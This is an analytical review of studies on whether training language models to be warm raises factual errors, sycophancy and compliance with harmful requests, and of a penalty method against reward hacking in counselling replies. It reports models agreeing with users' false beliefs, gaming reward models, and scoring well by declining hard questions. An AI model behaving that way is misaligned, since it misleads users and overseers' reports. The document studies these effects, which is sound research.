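Sadness more than doubled the gap for Qwen-32B and both Llama models, but it reduced the gap for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five and had fairly small gaps throughout. Stronger models may be less affected, but one model is weak evidence, and the figures may not hold for the assistants of late 2026.

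Still, developers should worry about sad users who ask factual questions. If the sleepless man asked which sleeping pills he could safely take with his other medicine, he would need the right answer more than a friend. A model trained to be warm about everything seems more likely, on average, to give him the wrong one.

### Where the range of 10 to 30 points comes from

According to the abstract, the warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals, which is hard to reconcile with an average increase of 7.43 points. The preprint's figures suggest that the range describes the worst-affected cases. The researchers tested five models on nine kinds of message, each with and without a false belief, for a total of 90 combinations. The gap was at least 10 points in only about a third of these, nearly all involving Qwen-32B or Mistral-Small.

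The largest gap was 27.5 points, for Qwen-32B when a sad user stated a false belief. This figure combines four question sets, so the gap on a single set could have been larger. The range is a better guide to how bad the effects of warmth training could get than the average, which better reflects the effect on a typical model answering a plain question.

Rocher and colleagues add to the confusion in the press release by writing that the warm models made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". If a model gets 20% of answers wrong, a rise of 10 per cent would take it to 22%, while a rise of 10 percentage points would take it to 30%. Measured in per cent, the average increase was the 60% given above, so the press release understates the result on plain questions, while the abstract makes it look larger than it typically was.

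### Other explanations for the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the tone it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8B scored 8.6 points lower on MMLU. This suggests that most of the models kept their knowledge but used it less reliably in open conversation. A developer who ran only the standard tests would probably miss the problem. The researchers don't know which features of a task cause the errors.

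Training for warmth hardly changed how often the models refused requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The largest change was for Llama-70B, which refused 95.4% of them before the training and 93.5% after it.

Refusals of ordinary medical questions changed more. According to the preprint, the original Llama-70B declined 633 of 14,000 medical queries, and the warm version declined 50. Llama-8B went from 708 to 56. The researchers left refusals out of the scores, so they graded the two warm models on some questions that the originals had declined. If those questions were unusually hard, they would explain a little of the rise in errors, but not much, because they affect only about 5% of the medical replies from two of the five models.

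Differences in reply length explain little of the rise in errors. The warm replies averaged 734 characters and the original ones 877, and the grading instructions favoured longer replies because they counted a reply as correct if any part of it matched the right answer. But each extra 100 characters went with only 0.32 points fewer errors, so a difference of 143 characters accounts for less than half a point. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found a rise of 6.99 points.

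The most informative check was to train models to be cold instead. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the same conversations in a direct, concise style without reassurance, then fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the results. Depending on the condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. Qwen-32B and GPT-4o stayed close to their original accuracy, while Llama-70B improved. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

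The cold models were also fine-tuned on rewritten conversations but did not get worse, which is good evidence that something about the warm replies caused the errors. It doesn't completely isolate warmth, because the two sets of replies may differ in other ways, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge. The cold replies were also meant to be concise, which might help accuracy whatever the tone. For GPT-4o, the training itself differed too. Cold training was unstable, so the researchers had to use a lower learning rate, which changes the model less at each step and so has less opportunity to damage it.

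Finally, the researchers left three models unchanged and told them to be warm, using a system prompt with much the same instructions. They report that this reduced accuracy less, and less consistently, than training did. In the preprint's figures, Qwen-32B's error rate rose with every kind of message, by about 2 to 12 points. Llama-70B's error rate fell by 4.4 points on plain questions and rose noticeably mainly when a sad or angry user stated a false belief.

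### A hypothesis from human conversation

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learned the connection between warmth and error from people. People protect relationships by softening hard truths, telling white lies and avoiding contradiction, especially when the other person is upset. If human-written text often combines caring language with these habits, a model trained on it may learn the two together. Fine-tuning for caring language would then also strengthen the habits.

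The experiments don't test this hypothesis directly. It fits the finding that errors rose most with sad users, since that is when a friend is most tempted to agree. It fits less well with Mistral-Small's largest gap, which was on plain questions, where users expressed no emotion or false belief and a wrong answer wouldn't protect them from anything.

The researchers offer a second possibility, that the people who rated replies during the models' earlier training rewarded warmth over correctness. This is plausible because Shapira and colleagues found that reward models sometimes score agreement above correction. Both explanations could be true, and under either one the link between warmth and errors would come from what the models learned before the warmth training, and it might be possible to break. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples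 of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, but they didn't try either method.

### What the cold models can tell a developer

The results from cold training support making assistants less warm for people who mainly want facts. A reference tool that answers questions about drug interactions probably shouldn't sound like a close friend, and these results suggest that training it to be direct needn't make it less accurate. If a manipulation penalty has made such a tool more neutral, its developer could reasonably leave it that way.

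The argument doesn't extend to emotional support. Ibrahim and colleagues report the cold models' results only for the four sets of factual questions. Some questions came with a statement of sadness, but the researchers graded only whether the factual answer was right. A cold model that ignored "Nothing seems to be going right" and correctly named a Scottish politician would get full marks. The researchers found early evidence that the warm models also affirmed users too readily when giving personal advice, but they describe no such test of the cold models, and no test of either kind on people in a crisis.

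The cold training may also have preserved accuracy better than a biased penalty would. GPT-4o was told to keep every fact and present it clearly and efficiently, so the models learned from cold but useful examples. Those examples would have resembled the neutral reply to the sleepless man, which still told him to call his doctor. A penalty provides no examples and no instruction to keep the facts. If it pushes the model toward the detached, hedged reply instead, the results for the cold models are weak evidence of what will happen.

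The scoring would also have been lenient toward that kind of reply. Refusals counted as correct on the conspiracy questions, and the researchers excluded them from the scoring everywhere else. The cold Llama-70B declined 710 medical queries without penalty, somewhat more than the original and fourteen times as many as the warm version. The grader was supposed to mark a reply wrong only if it matched the incorrect answer or contradicted the correct one, so it isn't clear how an evasive reply that did neither would have scored. A model could do well on this test by declining the hardest questions, even though that wouldn't help the people who asked them.

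The results for warmth-trained models also have limits when applied to real products. Ibrahim and colleagues note that companies may use more sophisticated training that balances warmth against accuracy, and that messages combining a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may be fairly rare. But they trained on general conversations, and training a companion app on more intimate ones could have larger effects.

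The researchers tested strong warmth in every reply, but a manipulation penalty puts a narrower kind of warmth at risk, such as a brief "I'm so sorry. Please call your doctor in the morning" to someone in distress. None of these experiments shows that a model has to give up accuracy to say that. In principle, a model could be kind to the man who can't sleep and plain with someone who asks for the date of a battle, but the researchers didn't train a model to make that distinction.

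### Warmth and harmful requests

Warmth training might damage more than accuracy. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, June 2026) reported that it also weakens a model's resistance to harmful requests. This finding seems to contradict the *Nature* study, in which refusals barely changed, but the paper's detailed results are less clear than its summary.

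Their closest comparison with the *Nature* study takes conversations from the same source and uses the same instructions for making replies warmer. They trained four small models on the rewritten replies and gave them 300 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that each model appeared to comply with, before and after various kinds of training.

| Model | Before training | Warm replies | Blunt user messages, ordinary replies | Blunt user messages, warm and calming replies |
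|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 38% | 52% | 18% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 56% | 22% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 49% | 36% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 36% | 32% | 27% |

Training on warm replies made two of the models more compliant and the other two less so, and average compliance fell from 59% to 48%. On a second test, which included requests worded to get around refusals, one model became more compliant, two became less compliant, and the fourth didn't change. These results don't support the claim that warmth generally makes models more compliant.

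Cheung and Yang have stronger evidence from another experiment, which trained the models on existing collections of emotional conversations. After training on one of these, EmpatheticDialogues, three of the four models complied with 22 to 35 percentage points more of the harmful requests. But they cite earlier research that found fine-tuning on harmless, unemotional data can also weaken refusals. Because the experiment had no matching set of unemotional conversations, it can't show that empathy caused the increase.

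Several differences between the two studies could explain why their results diverge. The Llama-8B in the *Nature* study refused about 98% of harmful requests before warmth training, whereas Cheung and Yang's version already complied with 96%, so warmth training could hardly lower its refusal rate. Cheung and Yang also used a learning rate 20 times higher than the *Nature* study used for its open models, and trained for up to five epochs, whereas the *Nature* study selected the version after two. The two studies also used different requests.

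The difference in scoring may matter most. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether a reply was willing to help with the request, and two people who checked a sample agreed with it about 92% of the time. Cheung and Yang searched for about 30 stock phrases, such as "I cannot", and counted any reply without one as compliance. Their method would count a kind refusal in the model's own words as compliance, and a reply that says "I'm sorry" and then helps as a refusal. Because warmth training changes this kind of wording, some of the differences in the table may reflect how the models phrased their replies rather than what they agreed to do.

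The paper's breakdown of results by type of harm is probably mislabelled. It is labelled as coming from the same experiment as the table above, but its figures for Llama-3.1-8B after warmth training average 90%, rather than the table's 56%. They match those of the model trained on EmpatheticDialogues.

Cheung and Yang also tried to make models warmer without making them more compliant. They had GPT-4o rewrite the users' messages to be blunt and sceptical, then rewrite the assistant's replies to be warm and calming without giving in. They expected a model trained on these exchanges to learn that it can be kind to someone without agreeing with them. All four models became warmer than before training, and all four complied with fewer of the 300 requests than the models trained on ordinary warm replies. After correction for multiple comparisons, however, the difference in compliance was statistically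 significant only for Llama-3.1-8B. Two of the models also remained slightly more compliant than before training.

Cheung and Yang attribute the improvement to conversational style alone. But when they had GPT-4o rewrite the replies, they also told it to refuse harmful requests where necessary and to avoid sycophantic agreement, so the rewritten replies may have taught some caution directly. Still, in three cases out of four, the models trained on blunt user messages with the original replies, which had not been rewritten to be careful, complied even less.

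Those models provide the best evidence in the paper that warmth does some harm. When Cheung and Yang kept the blunt user messages and made the replies warm, compliance rose from 18% to 42% for SmolLM3-3B and by about five points each for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but fell by about six points for Mistral-7B. The keyword scoring makes even this comparison uncertain. The result is in the same direction as their main claim, but the effect clearly varies by model.

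In an analysis they describe as exploratory, Cheung and Yang also looked for a cause inside the models. A model's internal activity as it processes text can be written as a long list of numbers, and researchers can estimate which direction of change in those numbers goes with warmth and which goes with compliance. If the two directions are similar, training a model toward warmth might also make it more compliant. Ordinary warmth training made the directions less similar in all four models, including the two that became more compliant, so the measurement doesn't explain the rise in compliance.

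They conclude that warmth and compliance go together because of patterns in the training data, not because of empathy itself. Their results are too mixed to establish this, but other researchers, after training models on replies with a neutral tone, have also questioned whether warmth itself caused the errors in the *Nature* study.

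## Whether warmth or the fine-tuning data causes the errors

To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on cold replies, but not on ChatGPT's original replies. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues found that training on the original replies could by itself raise error rates. They conclude that the root cause is a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, rather than warmth. Their results support a weaker claim, because warmth also did harm in some of their experiments.

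### Training on unchanged replies

Shi and colleagues took 15,870 conversations from the same public ChatGPT collection as the *Nature* study, about ten times as many as that study used. They prepared three versions, one of which kept ChatGPT's replies unchanged. For the warm version, they rewrote every reply using the *Nature* study's instructions. For the matched version, they chose the tone by subject: direct for facts, mathematics and code; firm for correcting a user's mistake; professional for medicine, law and other high-stakes topics; and warm for emotional or personal messages.

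They trained three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1) on each version with identical settings, then tested them on eleven datasets. The table covers five, four of which appeared in earlier experiments. The fifth, MASK, tests honesty under pressure. For example, a prompt might request an article proving that the moon landings were faked, and the test would check whether the reply contradicts the model's answer to a direct question.

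Each cell gives the change in score, in percentage points, after training on unchanged replies and then after training on warm ones.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −14 / +2 | +1 / −3 | −27 / −23 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| MASK | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |
| TriviaQA | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| MedQA | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |

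Training on unchanged replies lowered 13 of the 15 scores, and warmth can't explain this because nobody had made those replies warmer. The best estimate of warmth's own effect is the gap between the two numbers in each cell. The warm version scored higher in nine cells, lower in five and the same in one, and it was never more than four points behind. Llama lost nine points on TruthfulQA after warm training, but it lost just as many after training on unchanged replies, so anyone who compared the warm version only with the original would have wrongly blamed warmth.

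The experiment doesn't establish why training on the unchanged replies did harm. Shi and colleagues point out that the training data consists of long conversations, while most of the tests use single questions. The models were also learning to imitate an older assistant, since the data dates from 2023. DeepSeek-R1 normally works through a problem before it answers, and training on ordinary ChatGPT replies may have taught it to skip this step, which would hurt its mathematics in particular.

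Some of the scores are also unreliable. Llama's mathematics score rose from 39% to 65% when the researchers changed only the system prompt, so a 14-point drop may reflect how the model sets out its working more than lost ability. MASK has only 125 items, so a difference of several points could be due to chance.

### Colder replies without a penalty

The researchers also tested the models on CounselBench, a set of mental health questions. GPT-4o rated the empathy of each reply from 1 to 5, under instructions that generic advice to see a professional isn't highly empathetic unless it also feels warm. Stock referrals should therefore score lower.

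| Model | Before training | Unchanged replies | Matched tone | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.47 | 3.25 | 3.36 | 4.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.95 | 3.04 | 3.16 | 4.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 3.32 | 4.49 |

Training on unchanged replies made all three models less empathetic, even without a detector or penalty. A model that imitates replies less caring than its own will probably become less caring. The researchers had also balanced the conversations by type, so only about a sixth asked for advice and about a sixth were technical. Most of the examples would have taught the models little about comforting people.

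A developer who notices colder replies after adding a manipulation penalty would therefore need to compare the model with a copy trained the same way but with λ set to zero.

Models that lost empathy didn't reliably score better on other measures. After training on unchanged replies, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 were colder and scored lower on all five tests in the first table. Qwen3 became much more honest on MASK but scored lower on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA. The cold models in the *Nature* study stayed about as accurate or improved, but a developer can't count on colder replies being more accurate.

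The exact size of these drops is uncertain. The 367 test items include only 100 distinct questions, so some count several times. The system prompt may add more uncertainty. Nearly all of Llama's starting scores match those from a separate experiment in which the prompt told it not to add emotional language or supportive commentary. If the trained models received the same prompt, which seems likely, some of the drop could be due to their following it better.

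### Matching the tone to the subject

After matched training, the counselling scores were only 0.11 to 0.13 higher than those for unchanged replies, and still below where they started. Matched training improved honesty more. On MASK, the matched version of every model was the most honest of the three, and more honest than the original.

Shi and colleagues then built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. They took questions from ten sources, including mathematics problems, medical questions, harmful requests and counselling conversations, and assigned a tone to each source. About 40% of the examples got direct replies, 29% professional, 17% warm and 15% firm. GPT-4o wrote these replies. For a second version of the dataset, it wrote a warm reply to every question.

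These models lost much less, with no mathematics or TruthfulQA score falling by more than four points, even though the replies were warm throughout. Shi and colleagues take this as further evidence that the mismatch caused the losses. They may be right, but they also changed several other things. The new dataset was less than a third of the size, so the models had less training in which to lose skills, and GPT-4o wrote the replies instead of an earlier ChatGPT. Some examples came from the training portions of the datasets used for the tests. They also didn't test a version with the original replies, so the experiment can't separate the effect of warmth from that of the data.

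It can compare warmth everywhere with warmth only where it suits the subject. The table gives the share of honest replies on MASK.

| Model | Before training | Large dataset, warm | Large dataset, matched | Small dataset, warm | Small dataset, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 42% | 70% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 65% | 68% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 57% | 72% | 55% | 62% |

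The matched version was more honest than the warm one in all six comparisons, though sometimes only by a small margin. With the small dataset, training on warm replies to everything made all three models less honest and cut Llama's honesty rate almost in half. This fits poorly with the paper's title, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. The two versions used the same questions, and GPT-4o wrote the replies for both, so the data can't explain the gap between them. But the firm replies may also have corrected false claims more clearly, in which case the models learned from the content as well as the tone.

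Matched tone helped less with sycophancy. In the test, the model reads about a user with a stated opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, then must choose an answer to a question on that topic. Llama originally chose an answer that differed from the user's view 3.7% of the time, and the small matched dataset raised this to 9.6%. Qwen3's rate rose from 6.4% to 7.9% and DeepSeek-R1's from 4.3% to 5.6%. All three still sided with the user over 90% of the time. Many of these questions have no agreed answer, so the test measures deference to the user's opinion more than agreement with falsehoods.

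Fine-tuning on the small matched dataset also lowered Llama's score for writing code from 43% to 32%, and Qwen3's rate of safe replies from 93% to 85%.

On the counselling questions, the small matched dataset did about as well as the warm one. Llama scored 3.57 with matched tone and 3.61 with warmth throughout, DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.58 and 3.64, and Qwen3 scored 3.69 and 3.56. Five sixths of the matched examples weren't warm, so this is encouraging for anyone who wants to reserve warmth for the people who need it. However, neither dataset changed Llama or DeepSeek-R1 by much, and both made Qwen3 less empathetic.

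### Warm instructions without fine-tuning

A system prompt can make a model warmer without fine-tuning, so any resulting errors can't come from fine-tuning data. Shi and colleagues tried eight prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini. One used Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth instructions, and the plainest prompt banned emotional language.

Compared with the plainest prompt, the warm instructions cut Llama's score from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA, from 55% to 43% on MedQA, and from 43% to 22% on a test of medical reasoning. GPT-4o-mini lost 11 points on TriviaQA, although the scoring accepted only exact matches and may have marked some correct paraphrases wrong. Its mathematics score also fell at every step from the plainest prompt to the warmest, for a total drop of seven points. But the same warm instructions produced Llama's large gain in mathematics. The researchers think the instructions helped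 Llama organise its reasoning.

The prompts differed in length and detail as well as warmth, so they don't isolate the effect of warmth. Still, the losses are large, and they are hard to explain if unsuitable fine-tuning data, rather than warmth, causes the errors.

Another prompt asked for warmth where appropriate but said warmth must never lead the model to hedge a correct answer or agree with a wrong one. Under this prompt, Llama's honesty on MASK rose from 50% to 85% and GPT-4o-mini's from 12% to 66%. Their counselling scores also rose, from 3.47 to 3.78 for Llama and from 3.67 to 3.79 for GPT-4o-mini. This short instruction improved both honesty and empathy, at least compared with a prompt that bans emotional language, so the two don't have to conflict.

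A prompt that limited warmth to certain situations worked less well. It told the model to acknowledge feelings briefly on sensitive topics and not to add "unnecessary warmth" to factual answers. GPT-4o-mini's counselling score fell to 3.35, lower than when the prompt banned emotional language outright. Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini applied the restriction too widely. Llama did not, and scored 3.64. A model that learns from a manipulation penalty to avoid misplaced warmth could overgeneralise in the same way, most noticeably with people in distress.

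### A reward for empathy

The experiments described so far all trained models on example replies. Shi and colleagues also ran one experiment with reinforcement learning, which works more like a penalty, although their experiment pushed the model in the opposite direction. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 messages from emotional conversations. For each message, the model analysed the user's situation and then replied.

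A small judging model scored whether the analysis correctly identified the user's feelings, how warmly the reply was worded, and whether the reply met the need behind the message. The reward combined these scores as a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of them is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25, so a model can't get a high reward for a kind reply that misreads the user. The researchers added a smaller reward for general quality, which included the judge's estimate of accuracy, and a penalty for very long replies.

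The counselling score rose from 3.59 to 3.92. The TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29% and honesty on MASK fell from 26% to 20%, while the mathematics and TruthfulQA scores didn't change. The share of answers that differed from the user's opinion fell from 3.6% to 3.1%.

This looks like a mild version of the trade-off that Ibrahim and colleagues reported, but it is one run of one model. The fall on MASK is seven or eight items out of 125, which could easily be chance. The fall on TriviaQA is about 30 questions out of 500, which is harder to dismiss. The researchers also didn't run the comparison they demand of the *Nature* study, which would have meant training another copy on the same emotional messages with a reward unrelated to empathy. The messages themselves may therefore have caused the lower scores.

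### How well the scores measure warmth

Any claim that training made a model warmer or colder depends on how researchers measure warmth. Shi and colleagues compared several automatic scores with people's judgments. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic reply and a detached one of similar length and content, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a short neutral one. People rated the replies for empathy, and the researchers checked how often each score ranked a pair of replies in the same order as the median human rating.

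| Score | All pairs | Empathetic or detached, similar length | Empathetic or short neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend-versus-stranger score | 31% | 51% | 12% |
| Purpose-built classifier | 76% | 61% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 57% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 60% | over 99% |

SocioT Warmth, the GPT-2 friend-versus-stranger score that Ibrahim and colleagues used, did worse than chance overall because it nearly always rated the short neutral reply higher. In a handful of examples that Shi and colleagues wrote themselves, "Just OK." scored highest, at 0.187, and an expression of sympathy with an offer to listen scored lowest, at 0.091.

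This casts doubt on the score but only somewhat weakens the *Nature* study. Its warm models wrote shorter replies than the originals, so the score's bias toward short text could have exaggerated how much warmer they became. But human raters also found them warmer, and the training replies came from instructions that explicitly asked for warmth. The score may also be measuring closeness instead of empathy, since a friend might well say "Just OK." The flaw matters more where the researchers used the score to choose which stage of training to test and to adjust GPT-4o's training to match the other models, because the score doesn't reliably measure how much warmer one model is than another.

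The middle column, which covers pairs of replies with similar length and content that differed mainly in tone, is more worrying for anyone trying to detect coldness. Even the best score agreed with people only 61% of the time on these pairs. The researchers counted near-ties as disagreements, which lowers every figure, but the judges clearly found these pairs much harder. A penalty could easily produce this kind of difference by removing "I'm so sorry" from a reply and leaving the advice alone. Automatic judges might miss the change, so a developer would need people to rate the replies as well.

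GPT-4o assigned these scores using the same instructions as for the counselling scores. Qwen3's drop of 0.91 after training on unchanged replies is therefore more convincing than Llama's drop of 0.22, although all three models moved in the same direction, which adds some support.

### Weighing the two controls

The results for the cold models in the *Nature* study suggest that fine-tuning does little harm unless the replies are warm. But Shi and colleagues' results suggest that it can do a lot of harm even when the training replies are left unchanged. Both can be true, because the experiments differed in almost every respect.

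| | Cold replies | Unchanged replies |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen-32B, Llama-70B, GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
| Conversations | 1,617 | 15,870 |
| Learning rate, open models | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Source of the replies | GPT-4o, told to be direct and concise | ChatGPT's originals |
| Answers to factual questions | Free-form | Mostly multiple choice or exact match |
| Sad users and false beliefs added | Yes | No |

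Larger models may well keep their skills better during fine-tuning, and the small models were also trained far more heavily. Even with two passes through the data, the open models in the *Nature* study processed about 3,200 conversations, a fifth as many as the small models, at half the learning rate. Heavy training on unsuitable data can evidently damage a small model whatever the tone, but this doesn't mean that the lighter training in the *Nature* study damaged its models.

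The studies also used different tests. The warm models in the *Nature* study made most of their extra errors in open conversation, especially when users were sad, rather than on standard tests such as GSM8K. Shi and colleagues mostly used structured tests on the models trained with unchanged replies, and didn't add emotion or false beliefs to the factual questions. They later tested emotional questions, but only on the original models and those trained on the small dataset. They therefore have no direct evidence about the conditions in which warmth seemed to do the most harm.

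In those conditions, the cold models' results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the fine-tuning data caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues found that when a user was sad but stated no false belief, the warm Qwen-32B lost 20.8 points of accuracy and the cold one lost 0.6. Llama-70B lost 11.5 points after warm training and gained 4.4 after cold training. Both versions of each model were trained on the same conversations with the same settings, so a mismatch between the training data and the tests would have affected both. Shi and colleagues don't discuss the cold models, which they need to do to show that warmth didn't cause the errors.

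However, the cold models aren't a neutral baseline. GPT-4o wrote their training replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, and the concise style that resulted may have improved accuracy, since the cold Llama-70B gained seven points on plain questions. A model trained on the unchanged replies might have scored between the cold and warm models. If so, part of the gap between them comes from concise writing, and warmth reduces accuracy by less than the full gap.

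The evidence that warmth causes the errors is weakest for the smaller models in the *Nature* study, because the researchers trained no cold version of Llama-8B or Mistral-Small. Llama-8B also did worse on a standard knowledge test after warm training, which suggests some general damage. Yet its warm version lost only 0.2 points on plain questions, compared with 13 points with sad users. General damage should have lowered its score on plain questions too, unless any fine-tuning makes a small model easier to distract with emotion.

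Warmth in every reply therefore probably caused many of the extra errors in the larger models, particularly with sad users, but the cause in the smaller models is still unclear. A search found no reply from Ibrahim and colleagues to the new paper. They had claimed only that changes related to warmth "probably" drive the errors, and they wrote that other ways of adding warmth might not have the same effect.

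An inexpensive experiment could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers could train Llama-8B on the 1,617 conversations with ChatGPT's original replies, keep the other settings from the *Nature* study, and ask the same questions in prompts where the user expresses sadness. If accuracy fell by about 13 points, the data or the fine-tuning would be causing the errors, whereas little change would mean that warmth causes them.

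A fuller experiment would train small and large models on unchanged, cold and warm replies, and repeat each run to measure how much results vary by chance. It would also need replies that GPT-4o had rewritten without changing the tone, because a newer model may correct or shorten old replies as it rewrites them. Human ratings of the trained models' replies to distressed users would show whether any model that stayed accurate also stayed warm.

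## An experiment in which penalties improved counselling replies

Baldo and colleagues at the health company Sword Health subtracted penalties from the reward during reinforcement learning, as a developer would with a manipulation detector. The experiments on warmth and accuracy mostly trained models on example replies instead. The penalties targeted stylistic habits in counselling replies, such as asking several questions at once. By the end of training, the model scored higher on a counselling benchmark than one trained without penalties. This experiment appears to be the closest published test of how penalties affect conversational style, and its main result gives some reason to doubt that penalties have to make a model colder.

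The method, Dynalize, is meant to limit reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its reward-model score without improving its replies, or even while making them worse.

### How Dynalize writes and applies penalties

The researchers started with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with extra fine-tuning for clinical appropriateness. They gave it parts of real counselling conversations from a private set of 10,000, and it wrote the counsellor's next reply. A reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences scored each reply. Training lasted 200 steps, and at each step Qwen wrote 16 replies to each of 32 conversations.

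Every five steps, a larger language model, GLM 5.2, read 32 recent replies, two from each of 16 conversations. Labels showed which replies had scored above the average for their conversation. GLM 5.2 then looked for a flaw that the reward model seemed to favour and described it precisely enough for a judge to recognise it in a single reply. The flaw had to appear in at least two conversations. A second check discarded any penalty that overlapped with an active one, and at most one new penalty could take effect each time.

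A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, judged every reply against all the active penalties at once. Each match lowered the reply's reward by 0.5 points. If none of the replies sampled at a step matched a penalty, the training code retired that penalty.

GLM 5.2 was instructed to leave good qualities alone and to propose nothing if in doubt. The instructions also gave examples of what to look for, including excessive length, stacked questions and formulaic openings, so it is unsurprising that many of the penalties it wrote were about these.

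### Results on the counselling benchmark

Baldo and colleagues tested the models on the benchmark from *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025). One language model plays a patient with a detailed life history, the model being tested plays the counsellor, and a third model rates the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. Baldo and colleagues used 50 patients and ten-turn conversations. In the table, "end" is the average over the last 50 training steps.

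| Criterion | No penalties, best point | No penalties, end | Penalties, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Therapeutic relationship and alliance | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| AI-specific communication | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
| Overall | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |

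Without penalties, the reward-model score kept rising, but the benchmark score peaked and then fell. Much of the penalties' benefit came from preventing this fall. On therapeutic alliance, the penalised model finished only 0.03 points above the unpenalised model's best score, so a developer could have got almost the same score by stopping training early. The gain on AI-specific communication, which covers repetitive, robotic or formulaic language, is much larger, whether measured against the unpenalised model's final score or its best.

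GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and gave these ratings, so it might have favoured replies that avoided the flaws it had picked out. To check this, Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same conversations. The penalised model led overall by 0.46 points under Kimi-K3 and 0.64 under DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2, which is good evidence that the overall result doesn't depend on one judge. But the researchers report only overall scores from the two other models, so the result for alliance still depends on GLM 5.2 alone.

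They also report only one run with penalties and one without in this setting, so the size of the gap could be partly due to chance. We can be more confident that penalties helped, because they also did so in two variations on the counselling experiment and in a separate experiment on writing short stories.

### How well the scores reflect warmth

None of the five criteria measures warmth directly. A high score for alliance requires the counsellor to treat the patient as a partner, support their independence, offer balanced options, notice when the relationship is under strain, and avoid making them dependent. Warmth appears only in the phrase "consistent, warm therapeutic stance". A rather cool counsellor who offered choices and respected the patient's decisions could score quite well.

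The score for AI-specific communication is more informative about coldness. Mechanical language, shallow validation and excessive hedging lower it, and the top scores require a natural, warm tone. A model that had become stiff and evasive would be unlikely to gain 1.14 points on it.

Some kinds of warmth, however, lower the score for ethical conduct. The instructions list "I feel" as an example of blurring the assistant's role, so a judge might mark down "I'm worried about you" even in an otherwise excellent reply to the sleepless man.

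Reply length also makes the scores harder to interpret. Baldo and colleagues used an optional version of the judge's instructions that lowers all five scores if more than a tenth of the counsellor's turns run over four sentences. The model trained without penalties wrote longer replies, so it may have lost alliance points for length alone. When Pombal and colleagues applied this rule to 12 assistants, the average alliance score fell from about 3.3 to 2.9. That drop is larger than the 0.28 gap between the two models at the end of training, so length could account for the whole gap.

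Shorter replies can still be better for patients. Telling the 12 assistants to keep their turns under four sentences raised the average score when the rule was not in place. One psychologist who rated the conversations complained of having to reread long turns several times to understand them.

The alliance scores are also the least reliable. Pombal and colleagues compared the ratings of their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with those of four psychologists. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the conversations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation between the judge and the psychologists' average was 0.48 for AI-specific communication but only 0.17 for alliance, the lowest of the five criteria. The psychologists hardly agreed with one another about alliance either, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.19. A gain of 0.28 on this criterion is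 therefore weak evidence that people would feel better supported.

The simulated patients may also have been too forgiving. The psychologists found that these patients shared their feelings openly and accepted suggestions straight away. A real person who felt brushed off might give shorter answers or leave, but a cooperative simulated patient would carry on, which makes a cold counsellor look better than it is. Baldo and colleagues used a different model to play the patients, but they don't report testing whether it was more realistic.

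### What the penalties targeted

GLM 5.2 wrote 20 penalties during the main counselling run. The table groups them by what they target, with invented examples.

| Target | Penalties | Added at step | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested explanations | 5 | 25, 57, 102, 162, 177 | "Slow breathing calms the nervous system, which lowers your heart rate, which…" |
| Overloaded questions | 3 | 15, 37, 97 | "Is it work or home? And when did it start?" |
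| Long restatements | 2 | 30, 117 | Three sentences repeating the user's story before a question |
| Hedging | 2 | 87, 112 | "I could be way off here, but you sounded angry." |
| Reassurance | 2 | 167, 182 | "There's no right way to do it. It needn't be perfect. Just see what happens." |
| Other habits | 6 | 5, 47, 62, 72, 152, 187 | Opening with "Okay, so" |

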